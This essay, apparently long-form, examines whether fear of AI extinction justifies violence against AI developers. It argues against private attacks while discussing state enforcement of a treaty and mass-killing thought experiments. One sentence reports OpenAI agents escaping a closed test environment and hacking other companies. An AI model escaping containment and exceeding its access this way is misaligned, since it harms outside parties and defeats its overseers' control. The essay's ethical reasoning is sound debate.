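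Some people think that the rule against killing the innocent has no exceptions. For them, the argument for violence fails however high p(doom) is and however well the violence would work. This view is consistent but hard to accept in the most extreme cases, such as when killing one innocent person would save everyone else on Earth. Robert Nozick, who popularized the term "side constraint" for such rules in 1974, left open whether they could be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

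*Deontology* refers to moral theories based on duties and rules. *Threshold deontology* is the view that these rules give way, but only when following them would allow some very high level of harm. A threshold deontologist might refuse to kill one innocent person to save five or fifty, but agree to it to save a million. It is hard to say where the threshold lies, or why one extra life should make the difference.

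Wherever the threshold for justified violence lies, human extinction seems to pass it. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked when anyone would approve of violence if not to prevent human extinction. They also argued that morality must come from humanity if it doesn't come from God, so the end of humanity must be the worst possible harm.

The participant is right that extinction is a large enough harm to justify overriding someone's rights to prevent it. But an act can be justified this way only if it would avert the harm and nothing milder would. If a dam is about to burst above a city, engineers may be justified in flooding a farm to relieve the pressure, but not in flooding a farm in another valley, because that wouldn't protect the city.

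A critic might object that this asks too much, since nobody knows for certain what an act will avert. How a threshold should apply to uncertain acts is a hard problem. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each innocent life taken. If expected lives count, killing one person would meet the threshold by lowering the risk of extinction by one in eight million, and the constraint against killing would protect hardly anyone. If the killer instead needs good reason to be confident that the act will avert the catastrophe, a chance that small is far too low.

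Requiring confidence fits better with what most people believe. Few would let a doctor kill a healthy patient for a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure that would save a billion people, even though the expected gain is 1,000 lives.

### The button

The LessWrong writer with the frightened friend imagines a case without this uncertainty, in which a button is known to stop AI development indefinitely but would kill millions of people. The writer "can see the argument" for pressing it. A commenter in the 2023 discussion claimed that several people had admitted, after some persuasion, that they would push a "nuclear button" if it were sure to work, but would never say so in public.

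Suppose pressing a button would kill five million people but stop AI from killing everyone. Someone who thinks the rule against killing has no exceptions won't press it, and someone who only counts lives will. A threshold deontologist thinks killing is wrong unless enough lives are at stake. Pressing the button saves about 1,600 people for each one it kills, which may well be enough, especially since the five million would have died anyway.

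The choice is harder when extinction is uncertain. With a p(doom) of 10%, the button saves 160 lives in expectation for each one it takes, but there is a 90% chance that five million people die for nothing. Anyone who goes by expected lives alone would have to press it at any p(doom) above one in 1,600. The median answer from AI researchers in the 2023 survey was 5%, which is 80 times that threshold. So if the button shows that believing in AI risk leads to mass killing, the same conclusion applies to at least half of the researchers who answered, not just to people with a high p(doom).

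The calculation also leaves out the harm a permanent pause would do. If advanced AI would have cured diseases, some people would die who could have been saved.

People who would press the button need not support real violence, because the example removes most of the reasons against violence. In the example, they know exactly what the button will do, nobody retaliates or restarts the work elsewhere, and no treaty is possible.

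Suppose a second button has a 70% chance of stopping AI without hurting anyone, and the deadly button will still be available if the second one fails. Everyone should try the harmless button first. Real attacks are worse than the deadly button in this respect, because they would probably make lawful methods less likely to work.

People who say they would press the button in the hypothetical admit that their rule against killing has a limit. They can still consistently oppose every actual attack, but their opposition depends partly on what they believe attacks would achieve, so it matters how reliable those beliefs are.

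### Distrusting one's own reasoning

When people asked Yudkowsky in April whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he replied that he hadn't said that, and linked to his essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). In it, he develops his idea that human minds run on "corrupted hardware". People who seize power often sincerely believe at first that they will use it for everyone's good, but then use it for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks this pattern evolved because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants.

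If Yudkowsky is right, the feeling that a forbidden act would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. His remedy is the paradoxical-sounding rule that, for the sake of the tribe, people should refrain from murder even when it would benefit the tribe.

A made-up example shows why such a rule could make sense. Suppose that out of a million occasions when someone considers murder for the greater good, murder really would be for the best on 100 of them. People recognize all 100, but on 1% of the other occasions they wrongly reach the same conclusion. That makes about 10,000 mistakes, so someone who concludes that murder is justified has only about a 1% chance of being right.

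A critic could answer that a 1% chance of saving everyone is worth taking, but it has to be weighed against the chance of making things worse, and here about 99 in 100 decisions would be mistaken.

The evolutionary story explains why people might overrate acts that bring them power or money, but an attacker who expects to spend decades in prison doesn't obviously gain anything. Anger or a wish to be a hero could distort a person's judgment just as badly, but that claim needs separate evidence.

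Yudkowsky also discusses thought experiments in which murdering one person is certain to save five. He suggests that people could refuse to answer because no human can be as certain as the example requires, but he considers this a dodge, since people are forced to make similar choices in real life. Any legal system, for instance, has to decide how many innocent people it will risk imprisoning to convict the guilty.

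Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) gives several reasons to doubt that people who know about the bias can correct for it by redoing the calculation. The second calculation may be as biased as the first. People who think they have outgrown their moral rules nearly always want looser ones, but if they were just correcting errors, they would sometimes want stricter ones. Forbidden acts also tend to go disastrously wrong for reasons their planners never thought of.

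Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules hold regardless of what a person knows. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry, killing eighteen people, to stop a shipment of heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. Yudkowsky "can't say a word against it", although he thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb even with the shipment.

A critic could fairly say that the person defending the rule has just allowed a possible exception. But the sabotage is a poor precedent for private violence. The saboteurs were part of the Allied war effort, and the loss of that shipment effectively ended the German programme, whereas AI development would continue after an attack on one company. If Yudkowsky is right about the German bomb, the sabotage probably wasn't needed.

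### Constraints or long-run calculations

Yudkowsky calls his view "reflective consequentialism". Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and he thinks people get better results by following a rule against murder than by judging each case. He doesn't think the rule is right in itself, and he wouldn't apply it to an AI that estimated consequences accurately and wasn't prone to being corrupted by power. He thinks such an AI could be right to sacrifice one person to save five.

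Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) defends a rule against assassination partly by considering what would happen if everyone made exceptions. Someone with a gun always thinks a given leader's policies are terrible. If all such people acted on that belief, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would either fall apart or turn into a security state.

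Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this argument applies even to someone who has judged the consequences correctly. Alexander imagines a brilliant forecaster who can see that a particular assassination would peacefully bring a better ruler to power. Far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and if the rule against violence exempted the real ones, the others would claim the exemption too. The rule is therefore stable only if everyone keeps it, including the people who could correctly predict that breaking it would do good.

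Alexander has trouble turning this into a general principle. A rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act would require Ukraine to abolish its army, because the world would be better off if every country did. His best attempt is that people may break a generally useful rule only when it has collapsed so badly that their enemies are breaking it and they are sure to lose if they keep it.

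The rule against assassination still works, even if, as some might argue, AI companies have already broken a rule by gambling with everyone's lives. Alexander doesn't think that even a successful assassination of a president would entitle the president's party to retaliate. He worries that people who want to break a rule will be too eager to see signs that it has collapsed.

A commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is so short, and that a community could no longer rely on it if it made an exception for people with good reasons. The post's author replies that most people already take it to mean "do not murder", which allows proportionate self-defence. That rule is still fairly clear, and it forbids killing someone because of a private forecast about what their work will do.

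The inference from a high risk estimate to support for violence fails whether the rule against murder is a side constraint or a policy that works best in the long run. The inference assumes that no side constraint forbids the violence. If the rule is a side constraint, that premise is false for any violence that breaks the rule, except perhaps when the stakes are above some threshold. If the rule is a long-run policy, the bridge principle is wrong. Under it, people should support whatever they think will reduce the risk, and people who do that cause more harm than people who keep the rule.

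Whether advocates oppose violence only because it fails or have a rule against it matters especially to the people who might become targets. Advocates who object only that violence is ineffective could be persuaded by a clever argument that it works, and employees of AI companies have good reason to worry about that. Advocates who keep a rule against murder, for whatever reason, will treat such an argument as a warning that their thinking has gone wrong. So "would you if it worked?" is a reasonable question, even though many of the people asking it are hostile.

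## Whether supporting enforcement by states concedes the point

Many safety advocates who would never attack an AI company want governments to stop superintelligence, and governments back their decisions with force. The poster who told Yudkowsky in April 2026 that his views justified any kind of violence was relying on this support for state force. Whether the accusation is right depends partly on what Yudkowsky had proposed, which people have misreported since 2023.

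### What Yudkowsky proposed

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought this was far too little. Writing in TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

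The article became notorious for a sentence about countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if one of them were building a large cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange".

Critics shortened this to "bombing datacenters", and some changed it to "nuking" them. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology. Yudkowsky's article contains no such proposal. Two days after it appeared, he explained that he meant the risk that another country would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, and that he still supported the taboo on using them first. Vice's headline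 is more accurate than its report, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange in the article.

The phrase "bombing datacenters" is a milder distortion, since an airstrike is a bombing. But it leaves out that governments would carry out the strikes to enforce an international ban, so it sounds like a call for private attacks.

The nuclear version has some basis in an earlier remark. Before the article, Yudkowsky had asked off the cuff how the world could get to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons. When people later brought this up, he said he had forgotten the remark and had been trying to picture a world that survived, not proposing a policy. He said he would "recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

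The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a far more detailed version of the policy in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor all but the smallest groups of AI chips.

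The draft allows force under the name "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could seize or destroy the equipment. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member would have to say publicly what it was doing and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a regime.

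These limits address some of the worries about the 2023 article, but they leave a lot of discretion to powerful countries. A member could act first and be reviewed afterwards. The reviewing council would initially consist of the United States and China, so the two countries leading the coalition would judge their own strikes. The drafters also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

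### The consistency charge

The charge of inconsistency can be made from Yudkowsky's actual words. An airstrike on a datacenter could kill technicians and cleaners, who are much less responsible for the danger than the executives who ordered its construction. Yudkowsky would accept that, along with some risk of nuclear retaliation against whole cities. He also thinks that threatening such force without ever having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it, so he can't take much comfort in hoping the threat would be enough.

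Anyone who agrees with him has therefore decided that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify killing people who meant no harm. If that is acceptable, the critic argues, the moral question is settled and the only question left is which kind of force works best. A treaty supporter who condemns a private attack would then disagree with the attacker only about tactics.

The critic is right that people who would enforce a ban with deadly force can't also say that the rule against killing has no exceptions, or that no danger could justify force.

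People who support enforcement by states can still say that it matters who uses the force. Suppose a court sends a burglar to prison for four years. If a neighbour locked him in a cellar for as long instead, that would be kidnapping, even if the neighbour treated him as well as the prison would. The burglar is equally guilty and the street equally safe in both cases, so the objection to the neighbour isn't about tactics.

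Almost everyone distinguishes state enforcement from private violence for ordinary dangers. Drunk drivers kill more than 10,000 people a year in the United States, and most people want the police to stop them, by force if they resist. Hardly anyone concludes that private citizens may attack them. Critics of AI safety advocates make the same distinction. They want the police to arrest anyone who attacks an AI executive's home, but that doesn't commit them to supporting a mob that beats the suspect.

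In the debate with John Alioto, Shapira defended the treaty on similar grounds. Shapira compared a policy to a tree of possibilities, with one unfortunate branch in which somebody breaks the treaty and the other parties respond with force. Any strictly enforced agreement has such a branch, Shapira argued, so it is misleading to describe the whole policy as a call for violence because of it. Alioto objected that the TIME article made no exception for allies or for countries that had never joined. He asked whether the plan would mean an airstrike on a datacenter under the Kremlin.

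### Countries that never signed

Alioto objects to the weakest part of the comparison with ordinary law. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum thread on the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one commenter pointed out that attacking countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty" is not treaty enforcement. Another replied that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built such weapons could expect the convention's members to retaliate, possibly with military force.

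Yudkowsky soon conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that a declared plan to strike a non-member would be "extraordinary". He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that strike, so it is better evidence that states carry out such strikes than that the law allows them. Commenters added that Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 and that neither strike led to war, though neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

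A critic in another copy of the thread, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, agreed with the Israeli strike but called Yudkowsky's plan "an unprecedented sanctioning of force". The critic noted that many experts had feared nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, yet countries never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor.

A strike on a non-member is a borderline case of lawful force, because states would carry it out under a rule that they had announced in advance but the target had never accepted. Supporters of the strike would have to justify it as self-defence, and it would have to meet the same conditions as any other defensive force.

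Someone can support a ban on superintelligence and still think enforcement by states is too dangerous. One forum commenter said the plan made sense for a person with a p(doom) above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for anyone below 20%. But even someone with a fairly low p(doom) could favour the plan, and whether they should depends heavily on how likely enforcement is to start a war. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, which saves 400 million lives in expectation. If enforcing it added a 2% chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, the expected death toll from war would be 40 million, and the treaty would be well worth it. At a 30% chance, the expected toll would be 600 million, and the treaty would do more harm than good.

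### Predictable and avoidable

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky begins his reply to the consistency charge with a claim by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke that the government collects taxes by holding a gun to people's heads. If you refuse to pay, ignore the fine and try to escape from jail, someone will shoot you. As a child, Yudkowsky concluded from this that government is violence. He still thinks law rests on violence, but he now sees an important difference between two forms of it.

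In a country that works well, the state's violence is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a few known sources, such as the national and city governments, whose rules ordinary people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes can expect not to get shot. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet does just as much damage when a person in uniform fires it, but he thinks people are right to feel safer near someone calling for a law than near someone calling for street violence. He wants Altman, like everyone else on Earth, to be subject to a law against building superintelligence, and to have no violence to fear except the enforcement of that law.

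Yudkowsky also argues that only universal enforcement could solve the problem. If superintelligence were legal only in Iceland, a datacenter there could still kill people everywhere else. He contrasts this with cigarette smoke, which harms people near the smoker, so different cities can try different rules. A product that kills people on the other side of the planet requires an international agreement. Private attackers can't create a rule that covers every country, and other companies would continue the work that an attack interrupted.

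The argument that only universal enforcement works is about effectiveness, while the argument about predictable force is mostly moral. If a single private attack were to end AI development everywhere for good, the first argument would fail. The moral argument would still hold, because people would have good reason not to want to live in a society where anyone with a frightening forecast may attack them.

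Now suppose that a treaty would be perfectly predictable but wouldn't stop superintelligence. It wouldn't be worth fighting for, because a war that achieved nothing would waste lives even if everyone saw it coming. Supporters of the treaty need both arguments, and critics who call the disagreement purely tactical have overlooked the moral one.

Predictability also makes enforcement more effective, because a threat deters only countries that know about it. This is one reason Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes so bluntly. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite warnings as a sign that it would back down.

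But predictability can't be the whole moral difference between law and private violence. A protection racket can be very predictable, since shopkeepers who pay the gang know that it won't break their windows. An organized group could likewise publish a list of forbidden AI research and attack only the people who ignored it.

Yudkowsky's requirement that force come from a short list of sources helps a little. If one group may enforce its own rules, so may the accelerationists who think that delaying AI kills patients, and nobody could obey every group. But a town with only one gang would pass both tests. Yudkowsky also says that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest.

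In 1689, John Locke argued that people without a government have to judge their own disputes, and that they judge badly because they favour themselves and their friends. He concluded that they need settled laws and an impartial judge. Someone who attacks an AI company because of their own forecast makes the rule, decides who has broken it and carries out the punishment. The targets can't vote on the rule or appeal against it. A good legal system gives these jobs to different people, so that one person's mistake is less likely to get anyone killed. The draft agreement provides for a review, but it separates these jobs imperfectly because a member can act before the review takes place.

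### When the state breaks the rules

Locke also thought that people may resist a government that betrays their trust, so the same reasoning that favours law allows for rebellion. In a related objection, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but argued that states can be capricious and that the people fighting them are sometimes the ones following the rules.

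The commenter's example was the English Civil War. Charles I had raised taxes without Parliament's consent, and in 1642 he went to the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its members. War followed within months. The commenter thinks Parliament's use of force was legitimate because Parliament was faithful to norms that the king was violating, not because it was officially part of the state.

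The example does show that force isn't right just because a state uses it. Yudkowsky largely agrees. He wrote in 2023 that the line between lawful and unlawful force is "not always" the line between right and wrong, and that people can make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in Virginia in 1859 to try to start a slave uprising.

But Parliament's case depended on things a private attacker lacks. It was elected, though few people could vote. It had set out its complaints in public and offered the king terms before the war. It could point to existing rules he had broken. Developers who train large AI models are mostly breaking no law, which is why safety advocates are campaigning for one. Someone who attacked them would be enforcing a rule that no public body had adopted.

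What happened next is also a warning that even a cause with a serious claim to legality can lose control of its own army. In 1648 the army purged Parliament of members who wanted to make peace with the king, and in 1653 Oliver Cromwell used soldiers to dissolve what was left.

Brown is a harder case because no parliament backed him. The best argument for him is that the law had shut out the people he was trying to free. Enslaved people could not vote, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens and so had no right to sue in federal court. The wrong was also happening openly, so nobody needed a forecast to know about it.

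The danger from AI is still a forecast, and the people it threatens include voters, judges and the developers' own families. Some of them have no say, since a Kenyan can't vote for the American officials who regulate OpenAI and children can't vote at all. They have a real complaint, but an attacker who doesn't consult them gives them no say either.

### If governments do nothing

Another commenter on the essay asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act", since technology companies can spend enormous sums to influence politics. If the law doesn't act, the reply that only law can work would offer little comfort.

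It is too early to say that governments have refused to restrict AI. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders had by September proposed a ban on superintelligence and was about to brief other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". One senator's proposal is a long way from a treaty with China, but it does mean that restrictions can still be pursued lawfully. Yudkowsky also says he told supporters of a national ban on new datacenters that it would not protect anyone from datacenters abroad. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that politicians might have listened.

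If governments reject a ban, it matters how they do it. Charles I broke the rules he was supposed to govern by, whereas a legislature that debates a ban and votes against it follows its rules. Even AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so legislators could reject a ban in good faith and still be disastrously wrong.

If losing such a vote entitled one side to use force, it would entitle the other side too. After a ban passed, someone who believes that AI would cure their child's disease could justify attacking the inspectors on the same grounds.

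If a government ignored the danger because companies had bribed it, its citizens would have good reason to go beyond lobbying. They could strike or engage in civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law without violence and usually accepting the punishment. One commenter suggested that unlawful violence, like a hunger strike, can show that people are serious, but a hunger striker risks only their own life.

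Violence also wouldn't supply the worldwide enforcement that the government had failed to provide. Citizens would still have to persuade this government or a later one, and attacks would probably make that harder.

Yudkowsky rejected private violence even when he had very little hope that governments would act. In 2023 he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and added, "I expect that we all die." He was not certain of this, and he thought a coalition of nuclear powers might still decide to act if enough people changed their minds. Some readers will find his position unbearable because it limits people who expect to die to methods they expect to fail.

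The answer could change if a government cancelled elections and jailed its critics to keep building superintelligence. Its citizens might then have a case for rebellion, as Parliament did. But that case would rest mainly on the tyranny, and most of it would still hold if they thought AI was safe.

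## Whether refusing violence shows that the belief is insincere

Critics often doubt that Yudkowsky and his allies are sincere, arguing that people who really expected everyone to die would do more than write articles and ask for treaties. Many of the taunts that Zvi collected in April 2026 rely on this argument, including Trey Goff's "Have the courage of your convictions". A poster called bone wrote that safety advocates have "no beliefs worth dying or killing for". Another asked the campaigner Holly Elmore why she wasted her breath on tweets instead of bombing a datacenter.

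A critic who taunts campaigners for refusing violence can discredit them without discussing whether AI is dangerous, because they look dangerous if they endorse violence and look like frauds if they refuse it. Even a poster who calls safety advocates "decels", a dismissive nickname for people who want AI to slow down, described the taunts as "a bad faith attempt to elicit a desirable mistake".

Some people ask in good faith whether refusing violence shows that the belief is insincere. It can seem odd for someone to say that AI will kill everyone's children and then carry on with ordinary life.

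The accusations contradict each other. Bone called safety advocates cowards who won't do what they believe is necessary, and also said that they believe in nothing. They can't be cowards in this sense unless they believe that something is necessary. Other critics say that safety advocates secretly favour violence and condemn it only for public relations. Anyone who secretly wanted to attack AI companies to prevent extinction would still sincerely believe in the danger.

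### What behaviour shows about belief

Suppose a man says that the river will flood his house tonight, but he doesn't steal his neighbour's sandbags. Few people would conclude that he doesn't believe his own prediction. He may think that stealing is wrong or that a few sandbags won't hold back a river, or he may want to steal them but lack the nerve.

People's actions depend on their values, their willpower and their beliefs about what would help, as well as on how much danger they think they are in. Someone who attacked an AI company to prevent extinction would probably have to accept every premise of the argument for violence and also be willing to hurt people and go to prison. A peaceful person may reject any of the premises or be unwilling to act on them, so the critic has no reason to assume that this person doesn't believe in the danger.

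Refusing violence is weak evidence that a campaigner is insincere. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaigner is sincere, and that only sincere people would ever turn violent over AI. If one in a million sincere campaigners would do so, learning that this one is peaceful should lower the critic's estimate from 50% to 49.999975%. Even if half of them would turn violent, the estimate should fall only to 33%. It should fall to 10% only if about 89% of them would.

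The critic can't find the true figure by counting peaceful AI safety advocates, because the critic disputes their sincerity. Other causes offer better evidence when their supporters have shown their sincerity in ways other than violence.

### A fairer test

Failing to act is good evidence of disbelief when the action would be easy, permissible and effective. If a man says his office is on fire but keeps answering emails at his desk, when he could save his life by walking a few steps to an open exit, he probably doesn't believe it. But the fact that he hasn't attacked the landlord isn't evidence of disbelief, because an attack would be wrong and wouldn't protect him from the fire.

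Violence against AI developers meets none of these conditions. The attacker could spend decades in prison, most people think such violence is wrong, and there is little reason to think it would work.

One of the taunts in Zvi's collection comes closer to a fair test of sincerity. A poster called Zy joked that "AI doomers" prefer "paying them $200 a month to fund capabilities research", meaning that they subscribe to the companies' products. Cancelling a subscription is easy and harmless, so it is reasonable to ask a campaigner why they keep one. They could reasonably answer that $2,400 a year makes no difference to a company with billions in revenue, and that people who warn about AI need to know what it can do.

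A bet is a better test because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can prevent the danger. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes because so little money is at stake, but it does bear on whether he expects AI to end the world.

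People can also show their sincerity by giving something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably received their shares. Coxon still owned part of OpenAI, but he criticized that company too. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at the two companies, so he knew the work he was criticizing.

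Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was worried, although a sceptic could reply that his announcement had more than 115 million views and that a researcher with his experience can easily find another job. The fact that he has not attacked anyone is, at best, much weaker evidence that he was not worried.

The July 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Signing carried less risk than resigning, because senior executives signed as well. OpenAI also offered to contribute to the work, in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People could sign as a precaution, without expecting a catastrophe.

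### People who fear AI and build it

Continuing to build AI is better evidence that someone doesn't believe their own high estimate than refusing violence is. Quitting is legal, no moral rule forbids it, and a well-paid researcher can usually afford it.

The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, so they had less reason to repeat their company's marketing. Qureshi's *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* summarizes what she learned. Many of the researchers acknowledged the risks but thought that cures for every disease and a life of plenty would justify them. Many also thought that someone would build superintelligence anyway, and that they could best influence it by working at a leading company.

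Neither reason requires them to doubt the danger. They can think that possible cures justify the risk, or that quitting would achieve little because someone else would build it. In a more disturbing case, someone at a conference told Sun they were more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, "are still running the show" after superintelligence arrives. A person with that view could sincerely expect AI to replace humanity and keep working on it, because they think AI deserves the future more. Sun doesn't think the view is common at AI companies.

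Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A chief executive can mean this and still refuse to stop for good while competitors carry on.

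These explanations are also convenient for people who earn a lot of money by staying, so a critic can fairly suspect that some researchers have talked themselves into believing that their presence helps. But those researchers would be deceiving themselves about what quitting would achieve, and they could still be honest about the risk.

The size of the estimate also affects whether a researcher's actions cast doubt on their sincerity. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction may think the possible benefits of AI justify the risk, even if that seems reckless to everyone else exposed to it. Someone who gave a 99% chance could hardly make that argument. If they kept making AI more powerful, and didn't claim that their work reduced the risk or that someone else would do it anyway, it would be reasonable to doubt that they believed their estimate.

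Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Some executives may well exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that researchers with no company to promote gave similar warnings years before today's AI companies existed. It adds that the executives' motives don't affect how smart machines would behave.

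Franzen disputes the danger of AI without questioning anyone's honesty. He thinks, perhaps wrongly, that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its survival, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back.

### Opponents of abortion

In 1994 Paul Hill killed a doctor who performed abortions, along with the doctor's security guard, in Florida. Hill argued that people may use the same force to defend an unborn child as to defend a born one. The religious magazine *First Things* asked well-known opponents of abortion to respond. None of the 17 contributors to the resulting piece, *Killing Abortionists* (Alvare, Arkes and colleagues), endorsed what Hill had done.

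Their reasons correspond closely to the premises of the argument about AI. The priest Francis Canavan rejected the bridge principle, writing that nobody has a duty to prevent all evil, let alone a right to prevent it by any means they think necessary. Several others appealed to a side constraint from Christian teaching, that people may defend others but may not intend to kill. Cardinal John O'Connor added that no Christian may appoint himself detective, judge and jury.

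Bernard Nathanson, a doctor, thought Hill could justifiably have used lethal force if he had caught the victim starting an abortion and had no other way to stop it. But in Nathanson's view, Hill had acted as a general "dispenser of justice" while the courts, legislatures and peaceful protest were still open to him. Frederica Mathewes-Green rejected the premise that killing a doctor would prevent abortions. As long as women wanted abortions and the law allowed them, she wrote, "there will always be a taker" for the doctor's job.

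Mathewes-Green may have been too confident that violence would not work, since Jacobson and Royer later found that attacks on providers reduced abortion services nearby. But such a mistake would not be evidence that she was insincere about abortion.

Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, came closest to agreeing with Hill. He thought that people who took their own beliefs about abortion seriously would find the answer "jarringly plain", and he asked whether the press would have called Jews who killed guards at Auschwitz zealots. He held back because the public would take any endorsement as permission for lawless killing and there are strong moral reasons to respect even bad laws. Critics who suspect that some activists are more sympathetic to violence than they admit could cite Arkes, but it would be absurd to treat his restraint as evidence that he didn't really object to abortion.

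After Hill's crime, opponents of abortion faced the same dilemma that AI safety advocates face now. One reader wrote in First Things' *March Letters* (1995) that the contributors were in no position to condemn Hill because he was "an extension of themselves". *Baby Talk* (1995), an essay in the same magazine, instead took their condemnation as a sign that people in the movement "often say things they do not and should not mean" when they call a fetus a child. TIME's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* put the challenge just as bluntly, but granted that someone who thinks abortion is murder could reasonably reject killing doctors, because America is not Nazi Germany.

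AI safety advocates can give most of the same reasons: other developers would replace anyone who stopped, lawful methods are still available, and private citizens have no authority to punish people. Fewer of them would appeal to a religious rule about intending to kill, and Yudkowsky justifies his rule against murder by its long-run results.

Opponents of abortion have fewer reasons for restraint in one respect, because they think the killing is deliberate and happening now. AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and the deaths are a forecast. If people can sincerely believe that doctors are killing children every day and still refuse violence, it is easier to see how someone could sincerely fear a danger that may never arrive and refuse violence too.

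### Is it fair to accuse people of inconsistency?

Critics also call opponents of abortion inconsistent for believing that an embryo is a person but not doing more to prevent miscarriages or adopt frozen embryos left over from fertility treatment. In *Prolife hypocrisy*, Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger argue that such critics treat a varied group as if everyone in it thought alike. They say the critics also look at one belief while ignoring people's other beliefs and the many ways of acting on that one. Even if the accusation were true, they argue, the inconsistency would be a fault in the people and would not show that their belief is false.

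Someone can sincerely hold a high p(doom) and still refuse violence, for example because they are a pacifist or think that only a treaty would help. They may also have acted on the belief already, by changing careers or giving money to safety research.

Colgrove and his co-authors also say that such an argument, if it persuaded people, might encourage millions of them to do things that the critic thinks make the world much worse. In the AI case, someone who accepts that consistency requires violence can become consistent either by dropping the warning or by becoming violent. The critic wants the first but can't control which the person chooses.

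Simkulet (2021), in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments*, defends such accusations of inconsistency, arguing that the objections to them fail and would threaten ethical inquiry. He has a point, because people often test a moral view by asking what else it commits them to. If a campaigner said that every means of preventing extinction was justified, it would be fair to ask about violence, and the campaigner might then see that they had stated their view too broadly. But the critic has to begin with something the campaigner believes, and most safety advocates don't believe that every means is justified.

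### Climate activists

In 2007 the writer John Lanchester, reviewing books on climate change for the London Review of Books, found it "strange and striking" that climate activists had not committed any terrorism. He wondered whether they were too nice or too educated, but noted that terrorists are often highly educated. He suggested that perhaps even the people who cared most about climate change couldn't quite bring themselves to believe in it.

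Lanchester noticed the same resistance in himself and compared it to growing up under the threat of nuclear war, when he had tried not to think about a catastrophe he could do nothing to stop. He didn't accuse the activists of fraud or treat their restraint as evidence against climate science, which he accepted. People can believe something and avoid thinking about it, and some who worry about AI probably do.

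But his puzzle depends on his claim that terrorism is by far the most effective form of political action for an individual. If Abrahms is right that terrorist groups rarely achieve their goals, there is much less to explain.

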